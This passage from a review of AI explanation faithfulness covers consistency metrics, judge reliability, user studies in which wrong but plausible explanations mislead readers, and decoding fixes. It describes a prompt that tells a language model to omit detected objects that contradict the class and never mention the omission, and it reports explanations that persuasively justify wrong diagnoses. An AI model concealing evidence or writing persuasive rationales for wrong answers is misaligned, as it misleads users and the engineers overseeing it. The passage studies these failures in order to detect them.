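2. Average rⱼᵗ over all the words of the answer to get a list of contributions a, and over all the words of the explanation to get a list b.
3. Compare the lists: CC-SHAP = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

CC-SHAP is 1 if the answer and the explanation depend on the parts of the input in the same proportions, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the belly, the wing and the question contribute 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to the answer. If they contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If the explanation depends mostly on the question, with contributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, CC-SHAP falls to 0.56.

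The table gives the measure's results for four models from 2023 and 2024 on 100 questions about photographs. The models wrote their explanations after answering. The last two columns show how much of the total contribution came from text instead of the image.

| Model | CC-SHAP | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | −0.07 | 97% | 69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 0.12 | 89% | 84% |
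| BakLLaVA | 0.22 | 87% | 63% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.43 | 85% | 83% |

LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral answered almost entirely from the text, then relied much more on the image to explain its answer. We would expect this pattern if a model guessed from the question's wording and only afterwards used the image to support its answer. mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four, relied on the image to a similar extent for answering and explaining.

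CC-SHAP compares where the model's evidence comes from, not what the model writes about it. "It has a red belly" and "it has a white belly" could get the same score if both depend on the same patch of the image. Parcalabescu and Frank claim only to measure self-consistency, meaning similar use of the input, not whether the explanation supports the class. CC-SHAP is also slow, taking about 7 minutes per example on a large graphics processor and about 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models.

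Simpler tests edit the text of the prompt or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, but they gave contradictory results on open-ended questions. Three of the models appeared perfectly faithful when the researchers cut their reasoning short and perfectly unfaithful when they paraphrased it. This is probably because almost any edit makes a model reword its answer, and the tests count a changed answer as evidence of faithfulness after a cut but of unfaithfulness after a paraphrase. In one example, BakLLaVA located a horse first "on the sidewalk" and then at a city intersection, and both could be true.

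### Switching off neurons

Researchers can also test an explanation by intervening inside the network. Wojciechowski and colleagues generated explanations that describe the neurons that most influenced a classifier. Annotators read an explanation and chose up to five matching neurons from a labelled list. The researchers then switched those neurons off and ran the classifier again.

The predicted class changed in 66% of cases, and its probability fell by 0.34 on average. With explanations from an image captioner and from NLX-GPT, the class changed in only 20% and 19% of cases. This is good evidence that the neuron-based explanations contain more information about the decision. The comparison gives them an advantage, though, because a language model wrote them from the same labels that appeared in the annotators' list. For example, an annotator who read "detected water" only had to find a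 neuron labelled "water".

The wording stage could hide the cause of a wrong prediction. The prompt requires the language model to leave out detected objects that do not fit the class, such as animal heads for the class "dentist", and never to mention the omission. If neurons that respond to animal heads had caused a wrong prediction of "dentist", the explanation would omit the detail an engineer needs. The masking test might not reveal this, since switching off the remaining neurons could still change the class.

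The language model can also reinterpret a detail to fit the class. For example, an explanation for the class "volcano" included "a gusher of water, which could be interpreted as lava".

### Swapping internal states

*CAuSE* uses a different intervention to train an explainer for a finished classifier. An *interchange intervention* transfers part of a network's internal state from one example to another:

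1. Run the classifier on one example and record the activity of some neurons, chosen at random.
2. Run it on a second example, but set those neurons to the recorded values.
3. Make the same kind of swap in a copy of the classifier's final layers, which receives its input from the explainer's text generator.
4. Penalise any difference between the two resulting sets of class probabilities.

In the paper's illustration, the original classifier gives three classes probabilities of 56%, 24% and 20% after the swap, while the copy gives 36%, 33% and 31%. Training brings these probabilities closer together. If they match over many swaps, the copy reacts to internal changes as the classifier does, which is a stricter requirement than predicting the same class.

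However, the copy's input comes from the generator's raw scores for every word in the vocabulary, summed over all positions in the sentence, rather than from the finished sentence. These scores contain much more information than the words, so they could encode the decision in a form that no reader sees, much as leaky attribute scores do. A match between the classifier and its copy is therefore weak evidence about the sentence.

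The explainer learns its wording from human-written explanations, which normally justify the right answer, while the copy has to reproduce the class that the classifier predicted. These goals conflict when the classifier gets a training image wrong. The paper acknowledges that nobody has reference explanations for the classifier's actual decisions.

### One swallow, two kinds of test

Suppose, as before, that the classifier mistakes a red flower behind the swallow for a red belly. If we cover the flower, the prediction changes from "painted bunting" to "cliff swallow", but covering the wing or the breast has no effect. The tests would then judge three possible explanations differently:

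| Explanation | True of the image? | Accurate about the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| "It has a red belly." | No | Yes |
| "It has a brown wing and a white breast." | Yes | No |
| "There is a red flower behind it." | Yes | Yes |

The sentence about the red belly has a Visual Fidelity of 0, while the one about the wing and breast scores 1. If we used Visual Fidelity to choose between them, we would reject the red belly sentence, which helps an engineer find the fault. That would be the right choice for a reader who only wants to know whether to believe the label, because the false description of the belly is a reason to doubt the label.

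The sentence about the flower passes both tests and reveals the mistake, because a flower is no reason to call a bird a bunting. But a model could write that sentence only if it had some record that the red came from the flower rather than the bird, and losing that information is the classifier's error.

Tests of the same kind can also give conflicting results. An automatic image edit aimed at the "red belly" would recolour the swallow's white belly and leave the flower unchanged. The prediction would stay the same, so the faithful explanation would fail the test. CC-SHAP would probably give the same explanation a high score, because the patch with the flower would matter for both the class and the explanation.

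### How reliable are the measures?

He and colleagues had two experts rate 100 explanations and compared the ratings with the automatic scores. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| | Visual Fidelity | Contrastiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two experts | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Between each expert and the automatic score | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.44 and 0.39 |

The automatic Contrastiveness score agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other, although the experts' own agreement was not very good. For Visual Fidelity, the score was clearly less reliable than a second expert, even though another check found that about 95% of the generated questions were sound and about 95% of the verifier's answers were right. That check covered 210 questions for 100 explanations, and with only about two questions per explanation, one wrong answer can change the score by half.

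For the Unfaithful Perception Rate, Uppaal and colleagues compared Claude 4 Sonnet's judgments with those of two human annotators, both co-authors, on 300 chains of reasoning. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of perception steps and 0.69 for the number of untrue ones. On the science questions, the correlation for untrue steps was only 0.56, below the 0.6 that the researchers consider acceptable. They also compared only the number of untrue steps in each chain, so Claude and a person who each marked a different step as untrue would be counted as agreeing.

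#### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge model cannot detect a misreading it shares with the model it judges. In the test by Su and colleagues, four models read "cirto" as "Grito", so any of them could have confirmed another's explanation that mentioned "Grito". Even a judge with high overall accuracy can miss shared misreadings, because its few errors may fall on the same details that other models misread.

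Several of these studies used related models to generate explanations and to verify them. GPT-4o was both the default verifier for Visual Fidelity and one of the three models under test. When He and colleagues replaced it as verifier with Gemma-3n-E4B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score still separated right answers from wrong ones, by 0.061 with Gemma and 0.154 with Qwen, compared with 0.109 with GPT-4o. The result therefore does not depend on one verifier. It remains unclear whether a verifier is more lenient towards its own explanations, because the figures are averages and Qwen was also under test.

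The choice of judge matters even more for the edited-image test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the edits and judged the results, but 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did both. The lower score is about the same as the best open models had scored with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Ding and colleagues report this comparison for only one model under test, so it is unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Pro gives higher scores to a related model or Qwen3-235B gives lower scores in general. The two judges may also have chosen different edits.

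Uppaal and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected untrue steps with an F1 score of 97.8 out of 100. The reference labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, so the score mostly measures how well two related models agree. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation with human judgments was only 0.66.

#### When the edit changes too much

Image edits can have side effects that change the answer. Ding and colleagues ask for edits that alter only one detail, but one of the example instructions in their prompt turns a male firefighter into a woman and replaces the fire hose with a cello. If the answer then changed, we could not attribute the change to the hose alone.

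An image editor may also fail to carry out an instruction. The judge receives the written instruction and the model's answers, so it might lower the model's score for missing a change that was never made. Still, switching image editors changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's score only from 0.674 to 0.657, far less than switching judges did. Lv and colleagues reduced such problems by having people inspect every edited pair and reject unnatural ones.

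Covering parts of an image also has side effects. In a second test by Wojciechowski and colleagues, annotators used white rectangles to cover the details that an explanation mentioned, up to half of the image. The predicted class changed for 88% of the neuron-based explanations, but also for 50% of the captions and 60% of NLX-GPT's explanations, so large white rectangles are probably enough to confuse the classifier in many cases. Switching off neurons left the image intact, and it changed the class only about 20% of the time for the captions and NLX-GPT's explanations.

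### Results for wrong predictions

He et al. compare their scores for right and wrong answers, which is necessary to tell whether a measure can warn of a wrong class. The published results for the Unfaithful Perception Rate, DRF, the edited-image test, CC-SHAP and neuron masking combine scores for right and wrong answers, so a model could average well on any of them and still do badly whenever its answer is wrong.

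In some cases, testing right and wrong predictions separately would take little extra work. Uppaal and colleagues already recorded whether each final answer was right. The classifier in the neuron-masking study was wrong more often than right, so that study had plenty of wrong predictions to test.

On A-OKVQA, the product of Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness averaged 0.301 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A user cannot judge from this difference how much to trust an answer, because the same gap could arise if most wrong answers scored somewhat lower, or if a third of them scored close to 0 and the rest scored as high as the right ones. To repeat the calculation at the start of this section with real numbers, we would need the shares of right and wrong predictions that score above a chosen threshold.

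## How people respond to a consistent but wrong explanation

Most readers get an answer and an explanation without a quality score, and have to decide whether to believe them. When the answer is wrong, does adding an explanation make people more or less likely to accept it?

To find out, researchers need one group that sees answers with explanations and another that sees the same answers without them. Let Δ_wrong be the change in the share of wrong answers that people accept once they see explanations, and Δ_right the same change for right answers. If the system is right with probability p, the share of good decisions (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) changes by

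p · Δ_right − (1 − p) · Δ_wrong

An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the system raises both Δs. If the system is usually right, people make better decisions on average, even though they accept more of its mistakes. Average accuracy alone is therefore not enough to answer the question. Several of the studies below also have no group that saw answers without explanations.

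People's responses also depend on how easily they can check the answer. Some cannot see the image, some can see it but lack the training to judge it, and others can check the answer at a glance.

### Readers who cannot see the image

He et al. recruited people online and showed them a question about a photograph, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the photograph. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. The study used 100 questions from A-OKVQA and 100 from VizWiz. For each set, 30 people per condition gave 300 judgements.

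One group saw only the answer and explanation. Other groups also saw the Visual Fidelity score, the Contrastiveness score, both scores, or their product. On A-OKVQA, showing the product made people's judgements 11.1 percentage points more accurate. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected right ones 5.3 points less often. Showing either score alone reduced belief in wrong answers by only about 2 to 4 points.

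People who saw real scores did better than people who saw random numbers, but relabelling a score as general "AI confidence" made almost no difference.

These results show that people believed many wrong answers that they would have rejected with a little information from the image. They don't show that the explanations caused the false belief, because no group saw the answers alone. The accuracy figures also exclude "unsure" replies, so a person who switched from a wrong judgement to "unsure" would raise the group's accuracy without making any more correct judgements.

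He and colleagues had in mind blind and low-vision people, and people who work with robots and see only what the robot reports, but they tested neither group. A blind person asking about a tin in their own kitchen can also use touch and memory, and a robot's operator may have readings from other sensors. Both groups might therefore be harder to mislead than someone judging a stranger's photograph from text alone, but that is a guess.

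### Readers who can check the answer at a glance

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, included a group that saw no explanations. They gave question-answering systems greyscale versions of colour images and kept only the questions that each system answered correctly from the colour image and wrongly from the greyscale one. Participants saw the colour images and did not know that the systems had been given greyscale versions.

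In one example, the question was whether a scene of simple shapes contained more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. The system correctly answered no when given the colour image. When given the grey image, it answered yes and cited "a large yellow shiny cylinder", although it had no colour information and the scene contained no such object.

Eighty people saw the answers alone, and another 80 saw the same answers with explanations. They accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rate:

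| Judgement of the wrong answers | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99 (7.7%) | 86 (6.7%) |
| Unsure | 51 (4.0%) | 36 (2.8%) |
| Incorrect | 1,129 (88.3%) | 1,157 (90.5%) |

Δ_wrong is therefore about −1 point, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. Participants could see that the answer was wrong and noticed that the explanation did not fit. On a five-point scale, they rated the explanation's consistency with the image between 1.5 and 2.0 on average.

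Even so, the explanations improved people's opinion of the systems. Average ratings of overall competence after a wrong answer rose from 1.60–1.91 to 1.88–2.21, depending on the system and dataset. Ratings of the ability to recognise colours also rose, although the systems had received no colour information. These ratings are still low. Sieker and colleagues did not test the effect on how people treat later answers, but a reader who thinks slightly better of a system after each mistake may be less careful with the next answer, especially one that is hard to check.

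Their data also allow a rough comparison between a joint model and a two-step one. For wrong answers about everyday photographs, participants rated NLX-GPT's explanations 2.67 out of 5 for consistency with the answer, compared with 2.20 for PJ-X, an older system that predicts the answer first and explains it in a separate step. For consistency with the image, NLX-GPT scored lower, at 1.85 compared with 2.02. One would expect this pattern if joint training ties the text more closely to the answer. But there were only 16 wrong answers per system, and NLX-GPT also scored higher when the answers were right, so it may simply write better explanations.

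### Readers who can see the image but cannot judge it

Seeing the image is little help to people who don't know what to look for. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI system, which classified ten correctly and two incorrectly.

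Some people saw only the system's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the diagnosis, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023. The table shows how much the AI's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Form of help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
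| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, and written text had the largest effect in both cases. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the text raised acceptance of right answers by 4.8 points (13.4 − 8.6) and of wrong answers by 6.5 points (21.1 − 14.6). These figures give both Δs directly because, with only two possible diagnoses, a person who rejects a wrong one is right.

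At an accuracy of 10 in 12, the formula gives a net gain of 2.9 points, which matches the last column. Assuming people reacted to the text in the same way, it would stop helping on average if the system's accuracy fell below about 58%. This calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, although doctors would consider the missed melanoma worse.

In the researchers' statistical model, the extra harm was 4.8 points, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

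The written explanations rarely contained invented details. In one case, the AI system diagnosed an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and the text presented the mismatch between its two halves as a sign of cancer. A non-expert could agree that the mole was uneven and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations often cited criteria that were only partly met or hard to see in the image. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a university summary of the study, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

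### Readers with medical training

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care doctors to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. They report that the doctors benefited from the AI whether it was right or wrong. But this task was much harder. Without help, the doctors' first choice was right for only 11.5% of images, so a wrong suggestion could not lower their accuracy by much, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another would not lower it at all.

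When the AI was wrong, people in both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which covers the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports that the text had much less influence on people with more clinical training, but still had some.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found that medical training did not fully protect readers of chest X-rays from being misled. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 cases, 20 in each of four conditions: a suggested finding with no explanation, with a heat map, with text, or with both. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. A generator trained on MIMIC-NLE produced the text from the predicted finding and the image features.

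Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the finding was wrong, they judged how well the explanation picked out things in the image that would be relevant to that finding. A high rating for a wrong finding therefore means the text was fairly well grounded in the image.

Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the suggestion was wrong, however, people with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than people with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. The difference between text and no explanation was clearest when a wrong suggestion came with a comparatively good explanation. In those cases, people with the text were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI. Some of the study's effects lost significance after correction for the number of tests.

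Text seems to have misled people most in this study when it cited real features, such as the mole's unevenness, to support a wrong conclusion. As with the flycatcher rationale, checking each detail would not reveal the mistake.

Participants still ranked the text first on average and heat maps last. They also estimated that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. A hospital that chose its explanations based on clinicians' preferences would probably choose text, which gave the worst results when the AI was wrong.

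### Flaws in the reasons

People can also accept a bad argument because they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The verdict matched the benchmark's label in half of the cases.

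The researchers took sound chains of reasoning and edited some to omit an important step, add a contradiction or invent a detail. Participants first reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict right | Reported an error, verdict wrong | Agreement with a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 2.54 |
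| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 2.07 |

People seem only slightly better at finding invented details when the verdict is wrong. They report many more of those details, but they also report far more errors in sound reasoning. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 51 points for wrong verdicts and 47 for right ones. People who disliked the verdict seem to have been more willing to report errors.

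Missing steps were the hardest to notice, because the reader has to think of what is absent. An explanation of "painted bunting" that mentions the small size and short beak but leaves out the brown wing has this flaw. Missing steps were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A confident tone made people less likely to report an error. Across all the chains, 50.4% of people reported one when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement and trust hardly changed with the tone.

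People who missed an error in flawed reasoning agreed with the verdict more than those who noticed one (4.08 versus 3.30). Missing the error may have made people more likely to agree, or people who already agreed may have read less carefully. Participants also had to answer a question about errors before giving their opinion, which probably made them more alert than a casual reader. People bring their own moral views to these situations, whereas few have a prior opinion about a bird's species.

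In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 participants, both experts and non-experts, to identify bird species, first alone and then with AI advice and an explanation. The explanation was sometimes incorrect even when the advice was right. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, especially among non-experts.

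In a later experiment on architectural styles, described in the same paper, incorrect text explanations also left people worse at the task once they no longer had the AI's help. An explanation of a class justifies an answer, but it also teaches people which features to look for. A beginner who learns from a system that cliff swallows have red bellies may rely on that mistake when identifying other birds.

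### When an explanation gives the error away

A wrong explanation can also help people notice the error if it makes a claim they can check. In Park and colleagues' study, participants could see the image, and about two-thirds noticed an invented detail. They also agreed less with a wrong verdict when the reasoning contained an invented detail than when it was sound. Anyone who can see the image should be able to check the swallow's red belly just as easily.

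Marking a region of the image can make checking easier. In the X-ray study, Kayser and colleagues grouped the cases that had either a good explanation of a right finding or a poor explanation of a wrong one. In these cases, people with both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than people with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than people with text alone. The benefit of the combination remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

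This gain comes partly from accepting right findings, so it does not measure error detection alone. Participants' usefulness ratings are better evidence of error detection. Among people who correctly rejected a wrong finding, those with heat maps rated the map as more useful when it was less correct, while text alone showed no such pattern. A map that highlights the wrong part of a lung looks odd, but a poor sentence about the same lung can still sound reasonable.

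Heat maps can mislead too. When their quality did not match that of the advice, they lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

In the interview study *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification app tended to prefer explanations that drew boxes around parts of the bird in their own photograph over explanations that only listed the parts. Two said the boxes could help spot the AI's mistakes. One participant remarked that feet distinguish very few bird species, the kind of objection an explanation should let a knowledgeable reader make. These are opinions about prototypes and do not measure how many errors people caught.

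*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who made decisions without AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but the explanation did not significantly change how well they could do so.

### Newer systems and clinicians

Many of these experiments used older systems. Sieker and colleagues tested small specialised models, Kayser and colleagues a purpose-built X-ray model, and Xu and colleagues GPT-4V. Their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The findings on how people responded are probably more applicable, because those responses depended on whether people could check the claims and how convincing the text was, and newer models write at least as fluently.

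*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from language models raised physicians' agreement with suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. It also cites Jabbour and colleagues, who found that visual explanations did not undo the harm from a biased AI system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports the size of that harm: among 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, biased advice with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 points.

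*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from the clinical literature that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but do not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

In the more recent *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right, they corrected 64.3% of the answers they had gotten wrong, but they also gave up 35.4% of their correct answers when the model disagreed and was wrong.

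The physicians accepted good corrections more often than bad ones, so they did not follow the model blindly. But they always saw its answers with sources, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answers without sources would have misled them less. The confidence interval for the 64.6% is wide, from 51.0% to 78.4%, because physicians were rarely right when the model was wrong.

Recent models can still produce the kind of text that misled people in the older studies. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) hid the main lesion in 200 skin images and found that a medical vision-language model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The model tended to justify this diagnosis with generic reasons that did not come from the image. A doctor who read only the written answer would miss the problem, which would be obvious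 from the masked image.

Better recognition makes wrong explanations rarer but no less persuasive. Suppose a system is right 97% of the time and people respond to its text as the non-experts did in the skin study. Written explanations would improve their decisions by 0.97 × 4.8 − 0.03 × 6.5 = 4.5 points on average, more than the 2.9 points in the original experiment. But when the system was wrong, the text would still make people 6.5 points more likely to accept its answer, and average accuracy alone would not reveal this.

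## Ways to prevent or catch the error

Engineers can address a wrong class during training, or before, during or after the system writes its explanation. Some methods correct the class, while others leave it wrong and only make the text fit the image better, which does not always help. If a system still calls the swallow a "painted bunting" but describes its brown wing and white breast, a birdwatcher has reason to question the label. But in the skin cancer study, true details about a harmless mole made the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

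### Before the text: passing on the doubt

Suppose a classifier gives "painted bunting" a probability of 0.48, "cliff swallow" 0.44, and all other species together 0.08. If these probabilities are accurate, the top label is wrong 52% of the time, but a system that passes on only the label leaves out this uncertainty.

If the system passes on the probabilities as well as the label, the generator writes "red" 18% of the time, compared with 69% when it receives only the label. As in the earlier 60/40 example, this assumes that descriptions mention a red belly for 90% of buntings and 5% of swallows, and that the evidence in the photograph favours "not red" by 4 to 1. It also assumes a rate of 10% for the other species.

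The belly is also evidence about the species. Each class gets a weight for how well it predicts what the belly looks like, which is P(red) × 1 + P(not red) × 4:

| Class | Classifier's probability | Weight from the belly | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted bunting | 0.48 | 1.30 | 24% |
| Cliff swallow | 0.44 | 3.85 | 65% |
| Other species | 0.08 | 3.70 | 11% |

The swallow is now the most likely species, so passing the runner-up to the generator can correct the class. A hedged explanation might read: "This is probably a cliff swallow, but it could be a painted bunting. The wing is brown and the breast is white. A male painted bunting would have a red belly, and none is visible." The calculation assumes that the classifier had not already used the belly's color, because otherwise the generator would count the same evidence twice.

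Generators don't necessarily use confidence scores well. The scores did not help the models in *Tools Fail*, and Jin and colleagues' report generator did worse with the features behind a diagnosis than with the diagnosis itself. A generator probably has to train on cases in which the second-ranked class was correct before it can interpret a score such as 0.44.

A simpler option is for the system to abstain and send the image to a person. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and sending the image to a person has a loss of d. Answering with a top probability of p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should abstain when 1 − p is greater than d. In this example, 1 − p is 0.52, so the system should abstain if d is less than 0.52.

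The system can also give a broader answer. Swallows and buntings are both songbirds, so "songbird" is right with a probability of at least 0.92. In the test described in the first section, small vision-language models identified an animal's order about twice as often as its exact species.

These methods take almost no compute, but they miss confident mistakes. A rule that abstains when the probabilities of the top two classes are within 0.10 of each other would abstain on a split of 0.48 and 0.44, but not on a swallow that the classifier labels a bunting with a probability of 0.97. Confidence can be poorly calibrated on hard questions, as LLaVA's was on MMMU-Pro.

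### During generation: giving the image more weight

#### Residual Visual Decoding

Zhong and colleagues proposed Residual Visual Decoding for conversations in which an earlier reply contains a false detail. It needs no training. For each new word, the method

1. computes the model's scores for every possible word from the image, the conversation and the current question
2. computes them again without the earlier conversation
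3. blends the two sets of scores, giving weight α to the second set.

Suppose the conversation has made "red" nine times as likely as "brown", while the image and the question alone make "brown" four times as likely as "red". After blending,

odds of red = 9^(1−α) × (1/4)^α

If there are only two options, the model still writes "red" 60% of the time with α = 0.5, 34% with α = 0.8, and 20% with α = 1, where the conversation has no effect.

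A fixed high α would make the model's output stop reflecting what the user told it, so the method sets α separately for each word. It measures how much the predictions from the image and question differ from those from the question alone, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1. α is twice this divergence, up to a maximum of 1, so the image gets more weight when seeing it changes the prediction a lot.

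Zhong and colleagues tested the method on their planted false descriptions. To check that models could still use the conversation, they also inserted a six-digit number into an earlier reply and asked for it later.

| Model | Accuracy after a false description | With the method | Recall of the number | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.96% | 32.84% | 92.84% | 91.54% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.82% | 22.54% | 96.82% | 90.85% |
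| ShareGPT4V | 15.91% | 37.50% | 95.22% | 94.52% |

These are large gains, but LLaVA-1.5 scored 71.24% without the false description, so the method recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. Simply telling the model to answer from the image lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 13.41%. The main drawback of the method is the extra computation, because each word requires three sets of predictions instead of one.

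The method would do little for a model that names a class and explains it in the same reply, because it removes only earlier turns of the conversation. It keeps the current question and what the model has written so far in its reply, including "painted bunting because". With no earlier turns, the method is identical to ordinary decoding. If a user asks "Why is this a painted bunting?", the wrong class is in the question, so it stays in the input for every set of predictions.

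#### Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification

Jiang and colleagues kept this blending step in their method, CAVR (Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification), and added a second step at the network's intermediate layers. There, CAVR measures the model's uncertainty about the next word as entropy, which is high when many words are about equally likely. When the entropy exceeds a set threshold, CAVR finds the image features most similar to the model's current internal state and mixes them into that state.

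On their six-turn dialogues, these were the accuracies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent:

| Method | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 32.75 | 8.60 | 3.15 | 46.90 |
| Residual Visual Decoding | 32.80 | 8.95 | 3.30 | 47.20 |
| CAVR | 33.05 | 9.15 | 3.50 | 47.85 |

CAVR did best at all four turns, but at turn 5 it gave just seven more correct answers than ordinary decoding in 2,000 dialogues. Its largest gain for LLaVA-1.5 was 2.15 points, at turn 6. Jiang and colleagues write that CAVR significantly flattens the fall in accuracy, but these figures don't support that claim.

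Residual Visual Decoding gained 15 to 22 points on one benchmark and almost nothing on the other. A likely reason is where the false detail appears. In the six-turn dialogues, the question at turn 3 itself contains the false premise, so removing the conversation does not remove the premise. The question at turn 4 refers to the false detail as "it", which has no clear meaning without the conversation.

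CAVR's uncertainty threshold has another weakness. Once a model has written "painted bunting", it may assign a high probability to "red" as the next colour. The entropy is then too low for CAVR to add the extra image features.

#### Checking each step before continuing

FaithAct, a method from *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses outside tools to check the text as the model writes it. A language model lists the objects that each reasoning step mentions. One tool then estimates whether each object is in the image, and another tries to draw a box around it. FaithAct combines the two tools' confidence scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and has the model rewrite any step that scores too low.

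With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average score for steps that match the image rose from 48.2 to 58.9 out of 100 over four benchmarks. The same two tools supply the score and guide the rewriting, so part of this gain may only show that the model learned to write steps that those tools score highly. Accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, does not depend on the tools. It rose from 70.1% to 74.5% for Qwen but hardly changed for the other two models. Generating a chain of reasoning took 1.8 to 4.3 times as long, depending on the benchmark.

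FaithAct mainly checks whether objects exist, not what they look like. The swallow has a belly, so a step about its "red belly" could pass.

### After generation: choosing or rewriting the text

#### The phrase critic

The researchers who built the original bird system knew that it could mention features typical of the species but absent from the photograph. In Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), *Grounding Visual Explanations*, they added a critic that chooses among many possible explanations:

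1. The original generator writes 100 sentences for the photograph and the predicted class.
2. A program splits each sentence into phrases, such as "red belly".
3. A grounding model, which matches phrases to parts of an image, draws a box for each phrase and scores the match.
4. The critic turns the phrases, boxes and scores into a single score for the sentence.
5. After discarding sentences that are not fluent, the system outputs the one with the highest score.

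To train the critic, the researchers needed false sentences that were nearly right. Sentences about other photographs were often too different to be useful, or happened to be true. They therefore flipped attributes in true sentences, turning "red head" into "black head" or "yellow belly" into "yellow beak", and made ten false sentences for each image. The loss for a true sentence with score S⁺ and a false one with score S⁻ is

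max(0, S⁻ − S⁺ + 1)

The loss is zero only if the true sentence scores at least 1 point higher than the other sentence. If the true sentence scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.4, the loss is 0.4, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

Crowd workers then checked explanations for 2,000 photographs. The share of sentences in which every phrase was true rose from 52.1% to 62.0% in the paper's table, but from 51.5% to 59.7% in its text. Choosing sentences by the grounding model's average score, without the critic, did not help (49.9%).

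The share of individual phrases that were true rose much less, from 76.6% to 78.0%. The critic may therefore have favoured sentences that make fewer claims. If errors in different phrases were independent, the figures would correspond to about 2.5 phrases per sentence without the critic and 1.9 with it. An explanation with fewer claims is more likely to be entirely true, but it gives a reader less to check.

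In one failure, the critic accepted "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit. As in the earlier hypothetical example of a swallow with a red flower behind it, the colour is in the image but belongs to something else.

The critic cannot change the class, because all 100 sentences explain the same prediction. If the prediction is "painted bunting" and every sentence mentions red, the system outputs the least bad one. However, a low top score would be a warning that no explanation of this class fits the image. To check the class, engineers could also run the critic on sentences for both the bunting and the swallow and compare the best scores. The generator would then have to write twice as many sentences.

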